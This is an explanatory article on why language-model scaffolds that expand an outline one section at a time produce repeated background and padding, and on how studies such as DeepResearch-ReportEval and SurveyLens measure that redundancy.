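# Repetition and padding between sections when a language model expands an outline one section at a time

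## How a long document is written one section at a time

Many systems write long documents, such as research reports and encyclopedia-style articles, by having a large language model draft an outline and then write each section in a separate step. The sections often reintroduce the topic, repeat background from other sections, or end with a summary that adds nothing. Designers have tried several remedies. It is still unclear whether writing from an outline reduces this filler or only moves it elsewhere.

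### Model calls and context windows

A program uses a language model by sending it text, called a prompt, and receiving text in return. Each exchange is a model call. The prompt and reply together must fit inside the model's context window, the most text it can process at one time. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Current windows are very large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer page for the company's most capable model, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output.

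The window does not persist between calls, though. In each call, the model can draw only on the prompt and its trained parameters, so it has no access to a paragraph it wrote in an earlier call unless the program copies that paragraph into the prompt.

### From request to finished document

Suppose a user asks for an eight-section report on solid-state batteries. In an ordinary lithium-ion battery, ions travel between the two electrodes through a liquid called the electrolyte. In a solid-state battery, the electrolyte is a solid, such as a ceramic or a polymer.

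The program that handles the request, called a scaffold, splits the task into several model calls and assembles the results. The first call sends the model the user's request and asks for an outline. The reply might list sections on how the cells work, electrolyte materials, the contact between electrolyte and electrodes, manufacturing, safety, cost, electric cars and the outlook for the industry. The scaffold then makes one section call for each heading and joins the eight replies in order, often without changing them. Some scaffolds, such as STORM, which writes Wikipedia-style articles, finish with an editing call over the whole draft.

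Any of those eight sections could plausibly begin by explaining what a solid electrolyte is, because a reader needs the idea to follow the sections on safety, manufacturing and cost. The explanation would suit a standalone article, but if every section included it, someone reading the whole document would read it eight times.

AgentWrite, a scaffold that Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built in *LongWriter*, shows how much the outline can settle in advance. Its planning prompt tells the model to break the request into "paragraphs", which are in effect short sections, and to give each a main point and a word count between 200 and 1,000. They set the lower limit to avoid a fragmented text, and the upper one because GPT-4o, the OpenAI model they used, often fell short of longer targets. Each count is a word quota, a length target set without knowing how much there is to say. In their example,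 the plan for a history of the Roman Empire has fifteen entries. The first gives 700 words to the empire's origins, and the last gives 500 words to summarising its history, so the plan includes at least one closing summary before the model has written any of the article.

### What each section call receives

Scaffolds differ most in what they include in the prompt for each section. The table uses as its example the sixth section of the battery report, which covers cost.

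| Arrangement | What the prompt for section 6 holds | When the call can start |
|---|---|---|
| Independent expansion | The user's request, the outline, the instruction to write section 6 | As soon as the outline exists |
| Serial expansion | The same, plus the full text of sections 1 to 5 | When section 5 is complete |
| Summary or list | The same as independent expansion, plus a short account of what other sections cover | When that account is ready |

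In independent expansion, the model writes each section without the text of the others, and the scaffold usually runs the calls in parallel, so all eight sections can be ready in about the time the slowest one takes. The model can tell from the outline that there will be a section on electrolyte materials, but not whether that section will define a solid electrolyte or assume the reader knows the term, because it hasn't been written yet. Some scaffolds leave out the outline and send only the entry for the section being written.

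Serial expansion calls the model once per section, in order, and includes the text of the earlier sections in each call. AgentWrite works this way by default. Its writing prompt contains the original request, the complete plan, everything written so far and the plan's entry for the next paragraph, in that order. It ends with a reminder to output only the new paragraph, "without repeating the already written text". That wording is probably meant to stop the model from copying out the draft before continuing it, which is a cruder failure than defining a term twice.

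Writing the sections in sequence takes more time and requires the model to reread the earlier draft on each call. With eight sections of 1,000 words each, the second call includes 1,000 words of earlier draft, the third 2,000, and so on up to 7,000, for a total of 28,000 words reread to produce an 8,000-word report. Bai and colleagues accepted the extra time and reading after trying a parallel version, which scored lower on quality.

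A scaffold can also pass something shorter than the draft, such as a summary of the earlier sections or a coverage list, which is a short list of points already made that the new section should not repeat. For the cost section, the list might contain "solid electrolyte defined in section 1" and "ceramics and polymers compared in section 2". Another option is a scope note, an instruction fixed before writing that assigns points to sections. For example, it might assign the price of materials to the cost section and the definition to section 1. A scaffold can use a scope note with parallel calls because, unlike a summary or a coverage list, it doesn't depend on text that has already been written. None of these includes the actual wording of the other sections, so none shows how fully those sections explained a point.

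### Why designers split the work

In 2024 there was a simple reason to split a long document into sections: models stopped writing too early. Bai and colleagues took eight writing requests, half in English and half in Chinese, and set six target lengths for each, from 1,000 to 30,000 words. They sent these to eight models with context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. None wrote much more than 2,000 words. When the target exceeded 10,000 words, the average reply got shorter because the models refused more often. No reply reached the output limit in the provider's settings, so those limits did not cause the short replies.

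Bai and colleagues traced the length limit to fine-tuning, the stage at which developers train a model on example requests and replies. They trained GLM-4-9B on three versions of the same set of 180,000 examples, each with replies above a different length removed: 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. The resulting models wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. The two larger versions differ by less than 2 percent of the examples, so a small number of longer replies was enough to double the model's maximum length. When the researchers added 6,000 long examples produced with AgentWrite, two trained models reached between 10,000 and 20,000 words in a single call.

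Bai and colleagues also forced the chat version of GLM-4-9B to keep writing by blocking the token that ends a reply. This was no substitute for such training, because the model kept repeating what it had already written or produced strings of repeated words.

The 2,000-word figure depended partly on the task. *LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models tasks already divided into parts, such as writing a diary entry for every week of a year or choosing a use for every floor of a 100-floor tower. On tasks meant to fill about 16,000 tokens, GPT-4o mini completed 97 percent of the parts. The larger GPT-4o completed 67 percent, and sometimes wrote only a few examples instead of the whole. Wu and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning data caused such partial answers too.

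Newer models write much more in one pass, though not all do. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 story prompts with a target of 8,000 to 10,000 words. GPT-5 averaged 9,050 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8,929, Gemini 2.5 Pro 5,584 and Grok-4 2,765. GPT-4o, an older model, averaged 1,241. Models from 2026 still vary widely. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) requested stories of 8,000 to 12,000 words and divided the length each model wrote by the length requested. The ratio was 0.94 for GPT-5.4 and 1.09 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 0.57 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.37 for Gemini 3 Flash. These frontier models typically had a budget of 16,384 output tokens, which leaves little room beyond 12,000 words, so the results don't show how much more the models that came close to the requested length could have written.

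At shorter lengths, models now often write too much. All four of those models overshot when Rajendhran and colleagues requested 1,000 to 4,000 words. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test in which models write planning briefs capped at 3,000 words, Claude Opus 5 averaged 3,654 words and exceeded the cap in 27 of 30 briefs. GPT-6 Astra averaged 2,333 words and stayed under the cap every time. A current model asked for a 1,000-word section on battery costs is therefore at least as likely to write too much as too little.

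So a report of 8,000 words no longer has to be split, at least with the stronger models. It is less clear whether a model can write a good report of 50,000 words in a single call, even though OpenAI's limit of 128,000 output tokens would permit it. The tests with very long targets mostly cover older systems. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini for a story in 100 sections and got an average of 959 words, under 5 percent of the target. They sent each request five times and found that the length could vary widely between runs of the same model.

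Quality is another reason to split a long document. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight models write 16,000 tokens of fiction in one pass, while another model graded the text in short stretches. At the default sampling settings, the grades began near 5 out of 10 and gradually fell to about 2.5. The researchers had switched off the models' ability to stop, so some of the decline may come from forcing them to continue a finished story. In a separate test, where prompts called for at least 2,000 words and models were free to stop, 90 to 93 percent of the texts stayed coherent and free of loops to the end. The quality argument for splitting is therefore strongest for documents well beyond the length at which a model would stop by itself.

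### An older complaint and two explanations

Redundancy in text written from an outline predates these models. In *Hierarchical Text Generation using an Outline*, Drissi, Watkins and Kalita (2018) trained one neural network to turn the opening sentence of a Wikipedia article into an outline of topic sentences, and another to turn an outline into the article. They hoped the outline would keep the text focused. It lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, from about 31 to 21, but human readers did not find the articles more coherent. On a five-point scale for coherence, they gave 3.36 to articles written straight from the opening sentence, 3.14 to articles written from outlines taken from real articles, and 2.54 to articles for which the system also had to write the outline.

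Drissi and colleagues reported that the main type of error was "too much redundancy". Usually the system repeated a sentence in nearly the same form a little later in the same paragraph. This repetition is more local than eight definitions of a solid electrolyte in eight sections, and separate calls can't have caused it, because the system wrote each article in one go.

There are two common explanations for why models repeat and pad in long texts. One is that they cannot plan the whole text (the planning-deficit account), in which case a good outline should fix much of the problem by supplying the plan. The other is that training rewarded repetitive, padded text (the learned-incentive account). An outline would not change that habit, so filler should still appear within sections. Comparing text written with and without an outline can test this.

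## Restatement, padding and repetition that helps the reader

That comparison needs a clear definition of filler, which covers two faults. Restatement repeats, in the same or different words, a point already made in another section, without adding to it or using it for a new purpose. Padding is text that adds length but no point, fact or step of argument, whether or not it repeats another section.

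An editor can find restatement only by comparing sections, but can find padding by reading one section, because the section would lose nothing without it. Either fault can therefore occur alone. Suppose section 6 of the battery report, on cost, defines a solid electrolyte after section 1 has already defined it. The second definition is restatement but not padding, because section 6 would explain less without it. If section 6 opens with "Cost is an important consideration with many aspects", and no other section has a sentence like it, the opening is padding, even though it repeats nothing. If sections 4 and 6 have each explained why solid electrolytes are expensive, a last line in section 6 saying that they are expensive is both restatement and padding.

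Researchers classify restatement and padding differently. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) classifies the failures of AI research agents and has a category called "Redundant Content Piling", which could describe either fault. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) separates repetition from verbosity, but it measures repetition by recurring words and sequences of parts of speech, and verbosity by the length of the passage and its sentences. Length doesn't reliably identify padding, since a long passage can be full of facts and the sentence about cost above is padding at only eight words.

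### Where the two faults turn up

In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Long form article without repeating definitions*, a developer described producing articles of 2,000 to 4,000 words, and sometimes up to 10,000, with one model call for each subheading. In some cases the model repeated the same definition or warning under almost every subheading. Someone suggested including the text written so far in each call. The developer worried that putting too many instructions into one call usually lowered the quality. The thread includes none of the articles, so it shows only that one user noticed the repetition and found it annoying enough to ask for help.

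The developer was describing repeated background, which is a definition, figure or caution that several sections rely on and each explains in full. A section can also introduce the whole topic again, for example by explaining what solid-state batteries are and why people want them. Such openings often contain padding too, such as a sentence about the topic's importance that would fit in any section and adds no information.

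Repetition is harder to notice when a section makes the same argument under another heading. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) studied commercial systems that search the web and write a research report, and found that they often reuse material across sections "with superficial modifications in phrasing or analytical framing". One of their sample requests asks for the main challenges of solid-state lithium batteries in both laboratory research and mass production. A report might explain under the first heading that a solid electrolyte touches the electrodes poorly, and then explain under the second that manufacturers struggle with poor contact. The second passage is only a restatement unless it adds something new, such as what goes wrong on a production line.

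The remaining form is a closing summary or outlook. A summary at the end of a 1,000-word section mostly repeats that section, so it is padding even if no other section makes the same points. An outlook can be padding without repeating anything. "Further research will show how far prices can fall" usually is, because it would be true of almost any product. A specific forecast avoids this problem, but it may be repeated if the report has a separate outlook section. If section 6 predicts the price of a battery in 2035 and section 8, the outlook section, makes the same prediction, the restatement is in section 8 even though the forecast belongs there.

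### The same three points in different words

The two openings below are invented. The first begins section 1 of the battery report, and the second begins section 6.

| Section | Sentence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In an ordinary lithium-ion cell, ions travel between the electrodes through a liquid. | New |
| 1 | That liquid can catch fire when the cell overheats. | New |
| 1 | A solid-state cell has a ceramic or a polymer in its place. | New |
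| 1 | The technology could play an important role in the years ahead. | Padding |
| 6 | Any discussion of new batteries must also consider cost. | Padding |
| 6 | Today's rechargeable packs rely on a fluid electrolyte to carry charge. | Restated |
| 6 | Flammability is its main drawback. | Restated |
| 6 | Newer designs use a material that holds its shape instead. | Restated |
| 6 | Makers produce that material in small batches, so each kilogram is expensive. | New |

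The openings share only small words such as "a" and "in", but someone who has read section 1 learns nothing new from section 6 until its last sentence. A search for repeated phrases would miss all three restatements.

The marks involve some judgement. Section 1 says that the liquid can burn, while section 6 calls this its main drawback, which is a slightly larger claim. But section 6 neither explains nor uses the ranking, so "restated" is still the fairer mark. If the next sentence had compared fire risk with other drawbacks, the ranking would have been a new point.

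An editor could cut the second opening to one sentence: "The ceramic or polymer in a solid-state cell is expensive because makers produce it in small batches." This keeps the only new point and reminds the reader which material it concerns.

### Copying, loops and shared topics

A restatement makes an earlier point again and need not copy any of the wording, as the battery openings show. Most copied passages are restatements, but a section may quote an earlier sentence in full to examine it. Fan and colleagues' instructions for their LLM judge, a language model that scores text against written criteria, treat the same point in new words as repetition. The judge scores a pair of paragraphs from 0 to 4, where 4 means almost no repetition. In the worked examples, two identical paragraphs about teamwork get 0, and a pair that makes the same points in new words gets 1.

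A model can also get stuck on a sentence within a single call. In *HelloBench*, Que, Duan and colleagues (2024) tested about 30 models on long writing tasks and found severe repetition in Suri-I-ORPO, a small model trained to write at length. In an article about space, it repeated the sentence "They are used to send and receive signals" about satellites again and again. When asked for music to listen to while coding, it filled a numbered list with one musician's name from item 13 onwards. In a story about soldiers guarding a bunker, the men looked at each other nervously, wondered what was going on and heard that they had to stop the end of the world. The model then repeated these lines with the Antichrist as the threat, and again with Satan. More than 43 percent of its replies to prompts for stories, essays and similar pieces contained a sentence that occurred at least three times.

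Separate calls cannot explain these loops or the repeated sentences that Drissi and colleagues found. The loops also make a text obviously broken, whereas a definition that recurs in every section might read well each time. *HelloBench* has a separate error type, "Meaningless", which includes repetition of meaning and contradictions. Its example is a garbled essay about college roommates. That label doesn't suit a clear definition in the wrong place.

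Two sections can share a topic without restating each other. Sections on safety and manufacturing may both discuss the solid electrolyte, with one explaining how it behaves in a crash and the other how a factory presses it into sheets. *Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026), a system that explores a set of documents and writes reports on what it finds, uses this distinction to compare whole sections. Its judge looks for pairs that convey essentially the same information, even in different words. It is not supposed to penalise sections that cover related topics with different content, or a section that adds something new to another.

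A shared example or figure is harder to judge. Fan and colleagues tell their judge that using one example to explain different concepts does not count as repetition. But in one of their worked pairs, the first paragraph uses the Boston Marathon to discuss physical endurance and the second uses it to discuss mental resilience. The sample answer scores this pair 3 instead of 4 and lists the marathon as repeated content. The written rule is the better guide here because the second paragraph uses the race for a new purpose.

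One of Nomad's outlines, for a report on health care jobs, uses the same figure in three ways. The opening section recaps an estimate that the world will be short of 11 million health workers by 2030. The next section puts the estimate in a table with other evidence, and a later one calculates how many jobs would come from closing the gap. The calculation needs the number, so using it there is not restatement. Repeating it in the table is harder to justify, though a reader may find it helpful to see the figures side by side. If either of these later sections also explained again where the shortage came from, that would be restatement.

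### A test for useful repetition

Some restatements help the reader, so an editor needs to judge each one before cutting it. A practical test is whether someone reading the document in order would lose anything if a short reference back replaced the passage. If not, the passage is a surplus mention, meaning a full restatement that the reader did not need. The editor can delete padding without this test because it has no content for a reference to replace.

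The test depends on the reader because cutting everything that is logically redundant would remove too much. In *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning in Dialogue*, Walker called an utterance informationally redundant if something already said entails, presupposes or implies it. By this definition, about 12 percent of the utterances in 55 conversations from a radio programme on personal finance were redundant. The callers wanted advice and the host wanted to give it, so the redundant utterances probably served some purpose.

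Walker's explanation is that the definition assumes an ideal listener, who works out everything that follows from each remark and accepts every remark immediately. Real listeners don't reliably do either. In *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue*, Walker argues that repetition has two main functions. One is to give evidence that both people have understood and accepted a point, as when a caller named Ray repeats the host's "it does". The other is to bring a point back to the centre of attention. Readers don't reply to a report, so only the second function applies to a written document. It justifies repeating a point that the reader is about to use and may not have in mind.

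### Hard cases

An abstract repeats the document almost by definition, but the later passages supply evidence and detail that it leaves out. A pointer to later sections would be less useful than an abstract, because an overview helps people decide whether to read on and what to look for. Fan and colleagues leave the first and last paragraphs out of their comparisons because some repetition is acceptable there, and Jia and colleagues leave out executive summaries and conclusions for a similar reason. This exception is sensible for one abstract in a document, but not for a small abstract at the start of every section, since a reader going in order already has the overview.

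It is harder to decide whether to repeat a definition long after its first use. In *Limited Attention and Discourse Structure*, Walker describes a radio conversation that moves from certificates to retirement investments and then back. When it returns to the certificates, one speaker restates what the two had already established about them, although both still knew it. Readers of a long report face similar gaps and may have forgotten by section 7 what section 1 said about electrolytes. But unlike a radio listener, a reader can turn back, so the comparison supports a reminder more than a second full explanation. A phrase such as "the solid electrolyte, the layer that carries ions between the electrodes" is usually enough. If section 7 depends on a detail that few readers will remember, such as how one ceramic reacts with moist air, the author should repeat that detail too.

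Safety warnings are worth repeating because forgetting one can do more harm than a few extra words. If a laboratory guide tells technicians to keep lithium metal away from water, the warning should appear in full at each step where the danger arises, because someone with an open cell on the bench may not follow a reference to page 3. A section on prices doesn't need the warning. The forum developer's warnings may well have been correct, but a warning under almost every subheading is useful only if almost every subheading tells the reader to do something risky.

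People don't read a reference manual in order, although the test assumes they do. An engineer who looks up one fault code will not have seen the definition 40 pages earlier, so each entry may need to repeat it. The editor can still use the test by asking what someone who opened the manual at this page would lose without the repetition. People also read some long reports in parts, for example when a company sends the cost section to its finance team and the safety section to its engineers. Self-contained sections would suit those readers. The scaffold's designer has to decide which kind of reader the document is for, because that can't be decided separately in each section call.

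Finally, a section may repeat a claim to refute it. If section 5 reports a manufacturer's claim that its solid-state battery cannot catch fire, section 7 has to state the claim again before presenting a test in which the battery burned. The repeated claim serves a new purpose, so it is not a restatement. One sentence is usually enough to show what is being refuted, and the manufacturer's reasons are worth repeating in full only if the refutation answers them.

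## How repetition between sections is measured, and how much has been found

An editor can mark up one report by hand, but comparing systems means reading hundreds, so researchers mostly use automatic measures. The simplest measures count words. Others compare passages by meaning, often with an LLM judge, and then combine many comparisons into one number. The method of combining the comparisons affects the result almost as much as the judge does.

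### Why counting shared words is not enough

The simplest check counts the words or phrases that two sections have in common. This catches copied paragraphs and loops but misses paraphrases like those in the battery openings, where "Flammability is its main drawback" shares no words with the earlier warning about fire.

A word counter can also flag sentences that make different points. For example, one section might say "The ceramic cracks when the cell charges too fast" and another "The ceramic cracks when the factory presses it too thin." The sentences share five of their twelve different words, so a word counter would flag them much more readily than the pair about fire. But they describe different problems, and a reader needs both. Ignoring small words such as "the" doesn't help, because "ceramic" and "cracks" still match. Lowering the threshold doesn't help either, because a threshold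 low enough to catch the flammability sentence would flag every pair of sentences in the report.

Word counts have another weakness when researchers use them to compare a generated text with a human-written one. ROUGE, a common measure, counts the word sequences that the two texts share. In *SurveyLens*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested systems that write academic literature surveys by comparing their output with 1,000 human-written surveys from ten disciplines. They point out that ROUGE and similar measures let several generated passages match the same human passage. If a survey explains one method in four sections, all four explanations can count as matches. A longer text also has more chances to match, so a system can raise some of these scores just by writing more.

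Guo and colleagues' own measure compares sections by meaning. An embedding model turns each section into a list of numbers, and sections with similar meanings get similar lists. Each generated section can match at most one section of the human survey, so three of the four explanations would earn nothing. The measure also reduces the credit for a matched section that resembles another section of the same generated survey. If *s* is its similarity to the closest one, the section keeps a fraction of its credit equal to

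exp(−λ*s*),

where λ sets how severe the penalty is. With λ at 1, a section whose closest neighbour has a similarity of 0.9 keeps 41 percent of its credit, and one whose closest neighbour has a similarity of 0.3 keeps 74 percent.

This can detect a paraphrase that shares no words with the original. It can also penalise sections that only share a topic, such as sections on safety and manufacturing that both discuss the solid electrolyte. The final score also depends on how well the generated survey matches the human one, so a low score may have little to do with repetition.

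### Judging paragraphs in pairs

An LLM judge can be told to distinguish passages that share a topic from passages that make the same point. But Fan and colleagues found that a judge reading a complete report often misses subtle repetition, so their method, DeepResearch-ReportEval, shows the judge two paragraphs at a time.

The program splits the report into paragraphs and pairs them. GPT-4o scores each pair on the 0-to-4 scale. A 3 allows one or two minor repeats that don't disturb the reading, while a 2 means several repeats that disturb it somewhat. GPT-4o also has to list the repeated content it found, so a person can check the reasons for each score. The report's redundancy score is the average over all the pairs, and a higher score means less repetition.

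The number of paragraph pairs grows much faster than the report. A report with *k* paragraphs has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so 50 paragraphs make 1,225. If those paragraphs came from ten equal sections, 1,125 of the pairs would join paragraphs from different sections, so the average would mostly reflect repetition between sections. Fan and colleagues judged at most 30 pairs per report to limit the work.

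They gave 100 queries to four commercial research systems and collected the reports in August and early September 2025.

| System | Average length (tokens) | Average number of pairs judged | Redundancy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 20.4 | 3.71 |
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 25.5 | 3.52 |
| Qwen | 5,467 | 29.3 | 3.50 |
| Gemini | 9,235 | 29.5 | 3.15 |

All four scores are above 3, the score for slight repetition in the judge's instructions. But Gemini's average of 3.15 is too low to be explained by a few badly repeated paragraphs in otherwise clean reports, so repetition was common, at least by the judge's standard. About 85 percent of Gemini's pairs would have contained some repetition if every pair had scored either 4 or 3, and about 43 percent if every pair had scored either 4 or 2.

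Some of that repetition may be harmless, like the shared race that lowers the score by a point in the Boston Marathon example. Paragraphs in a report on one subject are likely to share some names and examples, so even a well-edited report might not reach 4. Fan and colleagues didn't score human-written reports, which would have shown how much repetition is normal.

The shortest reports had the best score and the longest had the worst, but four systems are too few to establish a pattern, and OpenAI's reports scored about the same as Qwen's despite being longer. The reports also differ in many ways besides length. For example, Perplexity's often use bullet points, which may leave less room for repeated explanation.

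The companies have not published how these systems write their sections. Gemini might have drafted each section separately or written the whole report in one call, so its score can't be attributed to independent expansion. Fan and colleagues suspect that the systems repeat themselves because they rely too heavily on a few sources. The companies update these products continually, so the scores describe the 2025 versions.

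### Agreement with human readers

To check the judge, Fan and colleagues had three experts score 120 reports written by Qwen's system. They then adjusted the judge's instructions by hand until its scores came close to the experts' averages. With the final instructions, the judge's redundancy scores differed from the experts' averages by a mean of 0.31 points on the 0-to-4 scale.

That is a small difference, but the test was easy. The same 120 reports were used to adjust the instructions and to measure the agreement, so the judge might do worse on other reports. The 120 reports also came from a single system, so the check doesn't show whether the judge treats Gemini's longer reports the same way. It would also help to know how much the experts' scores varied, because if they gave nearly every report about 3.5, a judge that always gave 3.5 would come close too.

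The 0.31 is an error for a single report. Averaging over 100 reports should cancel much of the random part, but not a consistent bias, such as scoring one system's style too harshly. The gap of 0.02 between OpenAI and Qwen is therefore too small to be meaningful. Gemini scored 0.35 below Qwen, the next lowest, which is a more convincing difference.

In a second check, different models wrote three reports for each of the 120 queries, and experts ranked the three. The ranking based on the judge's scores matched the experts' ranking exactly in 61.11 percent of cases. Three reports can be ordered in six ways, so random guessing would match about 17 percent of the time. But the judge's ranking used scores for both quality and redundancy, so it could have matched because the judge scored quality well, even if it was poor at detecting repetition.

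### How an average hides repeated passages

Even a perfect judge would leave a problem with the averaging. Suppose the battery report had ten sections and someone compared all of them in pairs, which makes 45 pairs. Four sections contain the same explanation of a solid electrolyte. Those four sections form six pairs with one another, and each of these pairs scores 2. The other 39 pairs have nothing in common and score 4. The average is

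(6 × 2 + 39 × 4) / 45 = 3.73.

A person reading that report in order would read the same explanation four times. Yet its score is slightly higher than Perplexity's 3.71, the best result in the test. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Fan and colleagues compare paragraphs, but repetition lowers the average even less when paragraphs are compared. If four of 50 paragraphs were identical, six of the 1,225 pairs would score 0. If all the other pairs scored 4, the report would average 3.98.

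The limit of 30 pairs also means the score can miss repetition. Fan and colleagues don't say how they chose the pairs. A random choice of 30 from those 1,225 would have only about a 14 percent chance of including any of the six identical pairs, so the report would usually get a perfect 4. Sampling is less of a problem for an average over 100 reports, because some samples will catch repeated passages, but it matters a great deal to an editor checking whether one particular report needs work.

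Reporting the lowest pair score alongside the average would help, provided the judge is given every pair. Reporting how many pairs scored 2 or less would also help. In the ten-section example, an editor would learn more from "six pairs scored 2" than from the average of 3.73.

### Comparing whole sections

Jia and colleagues cite Fan and colleagues' paragraph comparisons as part of the background to their evaluation of Nomad, but their own distinctness score compares whole sections. Fifty paragraphs make 1,225 pairs, while the same text divided into ten sections makes only 45, so a judge can look at every pair. Comparing sections also measures repetition between sections more directly, because no comparison falls inside a single section.

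Comparing whole sections should catch a section that makes another section's argument under a new heading, but it could easily miss repeated background, which makes up only a small part of a section. If two 1,000-word sections both include the same 60-word definition of a solid electrolyte, the other 94 percent of each may be new, and Nomad's judge would probably not count the pair as repetitive. A judge that compares paragraphs is more likely to detect the definition, if it is given the two paragraphs that contain it.

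Jia and colleagues also measure repetition between reports, because Nomad writes many reports about the same documents. They list six sample titles from a competing system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, which had received the same United Nations and World Health Organization documents. All six contain "crises" or "polycrisis". Each report could avoid repeating itself and still add little for someone who had read the other five. A system that writes only one report per request doesn't need this measure.

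### Counting surplus mentions

Instead of scoring pairs, an editor can count surplus mentions. The editor lists the document's main points, finds every full statement of each one, and counts the later statements that fail the test for useful repetition. The ten-section report explains a solid electrolyte four times, and the last three are surplus mentions if no reader needed them.

The table compares this count with the average pair score for four invented reports. Each affected pair scores 2, every other pair scores 4, and readers need none of the later mentions.

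| Report | Affected pairs | Average score | Surplus mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sections, one passage in four of them | 6 of 45 | 3.73 | 3 |
| 20 sections, one passage in four of them | 6 of 190 | 3.94 | 3 |
| 10 sections, four passages, each in a different two sections | 4 of 45 | 3.82 | 4 |
| 10 sections, one passage in all of them | 45 of 45 | 2.00 | 9 |

The second report has ten more clean sections than the first. These raise the average from 3.73 to 3.94, although the reader still encounters three surplus explanations. The third report has more surplus mentions than the first but gets a better average, because one passage that appears in four sections affects six pairs of sections, while four passages that each appear in two sections affect only four pairs.

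An editor can also divide the count by the document's length to make long and short reports easier to compare. Counting the surplus words shows how much reading time the repetition adds. If a 10,000-word report contains three extra copies of a 60-word explanation of a solid electrolyte, they make up 1.8 percent of the text. Readers may find three repeated definitions more irritating than a single paragraph of 180 unnecessary words, so the number of mentions and the number of surplus words are both worth reporting.

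Two editors may get different counts because they disagree about what makes a single point. One might count "solid electrolytes are safer and more expensive" as one point and the other as two. They may also disagree about whether a reader in section 7 still remembers section 1. Someone has to read the whole document to find the mentions, and an LLM judge could miss some for the same reason that led Fan and colleagues to compare pairs.

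A mixed method could reduce the work. The judge would score pairs of paragraphs and list the repeated content, as it already does in DeepResearch-ReportEval. A person would then group the listed passages by point and take the useful repetitions off the list, leaving the passages to cut. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues report a count of surplus mentions, so their results can't show how many a typical generated report contains.

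### Literature surveys four times the usual length

The clearest evidence about a scaffold with a known design comes from AutoSurvey, which writes literature surveys. It retrieves papers, makes an outline, has language models draft the subsections, and then integrates and refines the draft. This is close to the procedure for the battery report, with an editing stage at the end.

Guo and colleagues tested AutoSurvey and ten other systems on 100 topics, ten from each of ten disciplines. AutoSurvey's surveys had 4.00 times as many words and 7.11 times as many paragraphs as human-written surveys on the same topics. Surveys by SurveyX, another system built for this task, had 2.16 times as many words as the human-written ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that such systems produce bulk instead of coverage.

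Seven of the eleven systems were built specifically to write surveys, and Guo and colleagues ran them all on the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The five besides AutoSurvey and SurveyX wrote between 0.13 and 0.73 times as many words as the human authors. Something in AutoSurvey's scaffold must therefore contribute to its length, such as the number of headings in the outline or the length it requests for each subsection.

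Length alone doesn't establish repetition, because a survey with four times as many words could contain four times as many facts. To show what the extra text consisted of, Guo and colleagues examined one topic in detail, the data used to train programs that detect abusive language. The human-written survey's introduction is 259 words long, while AutoSurvey's has eight subsections and about 7,001 words, 27 times as many.

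The human-written introduction names specific policies, including an EU code of conduct and a German law on online hate. It also reports that 800 teams downloaded the training data for a recent competition between detection systems, and 115 entered a system. AutoSurvey's first subsection makes the same general case for the topic's importance, stating that the significance of the task "cannot be overstated", but the quoted part contains no policy, figure or event. According to Guo and colleagues, the next three subsections repeat nearly the same phrases and largely the same claims. The four subsections cover the importance of detecting abusive language, the role of training data, the effect on society and the difficulty of preparing the data. These can be separate headings in an outline even if a model writes much the same text under each.

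The example illustrates both faults well, since the empty claims about importance are padding and making the same case under several headings is restatement. It is limited as a measurement because Guo and colleagues chose it to illustrate a problem they had already identified, and its 27-fold difference is far above AutoSurvey's fourfold average. They quote repeated phrases but don't count repeated points. The comparison may also exaggerate the difference, because the human survey covers annotation and data sharing in later chapters, while AutoSurvey starts discussing the difficulties of preparing data in its introduction. Some of the 7,001 words may be misplaced rather than surplus.

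Guo and colleagues' other scores for AutoSurvey are mixed. On their measure with the redundancy penalty, it averaged 0.06, the lowest of the eleven systems, while the highest averaged 0.15. But SurveyX and SurveyForge both averaged 0.10, although SurveyX wrote about three times as much, so the measure doesn't just track excess length. When an LLM judge scored the surveys on outline, content and references, AutoSurvey came third, with 3.45 out of 5. For the content score, the judge was given sections trimmed for length, which could have hidden some of the excess. In a check with seven computer science researchers, the judge agreed with their preference between two surveys' content only 50.6 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

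Repeated claims remained in AutoSurvey's draft after integration and refinement. It is unclear how much of the repetition came from drafting the subsections separately, because Guo and colleagues didn't vary what the model saw when it wrote each one. The outline, the model's habits and the requested length are also possible causes.

### Redundancy as a share of all failures

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* reports a much smaller number. In DEFT, its classification of failures based on about 1,000 reports, "Redundant Content Piling" accounts for 2.51 percent of recorded failures and ranks eleventh among the 14 types. The most common type is invented but professional-sounding content, at 18.95 percent, followed by failure to gather enough outside information, at 16.30 percent.

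Redundancy makes up 2.51 percent of failures, not of reports. The shares of the 14 failure types add up to 100 percent, and one report can have several types. If reports had five different failures each, on average, redundancy would affect about 12.5 percent of them. The share also depends on how often other failures occur. If the agents stopped inventing content and nothing else changed, redundancy would rise to 3.1 percent of failures with no increase in repetition.

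To find the failures, the researchers first had five language models analyze what had gone wrong in each run and propose labels for the problems. The researchers then merged similar labels and dropped rare ones, and three human experts helped settle the final 14 types. A coder working this way is likely to notice a report that fills pages with repeated material, but could easily miss a clear definition that appears in four sections, particularly if the report also contains invented data.

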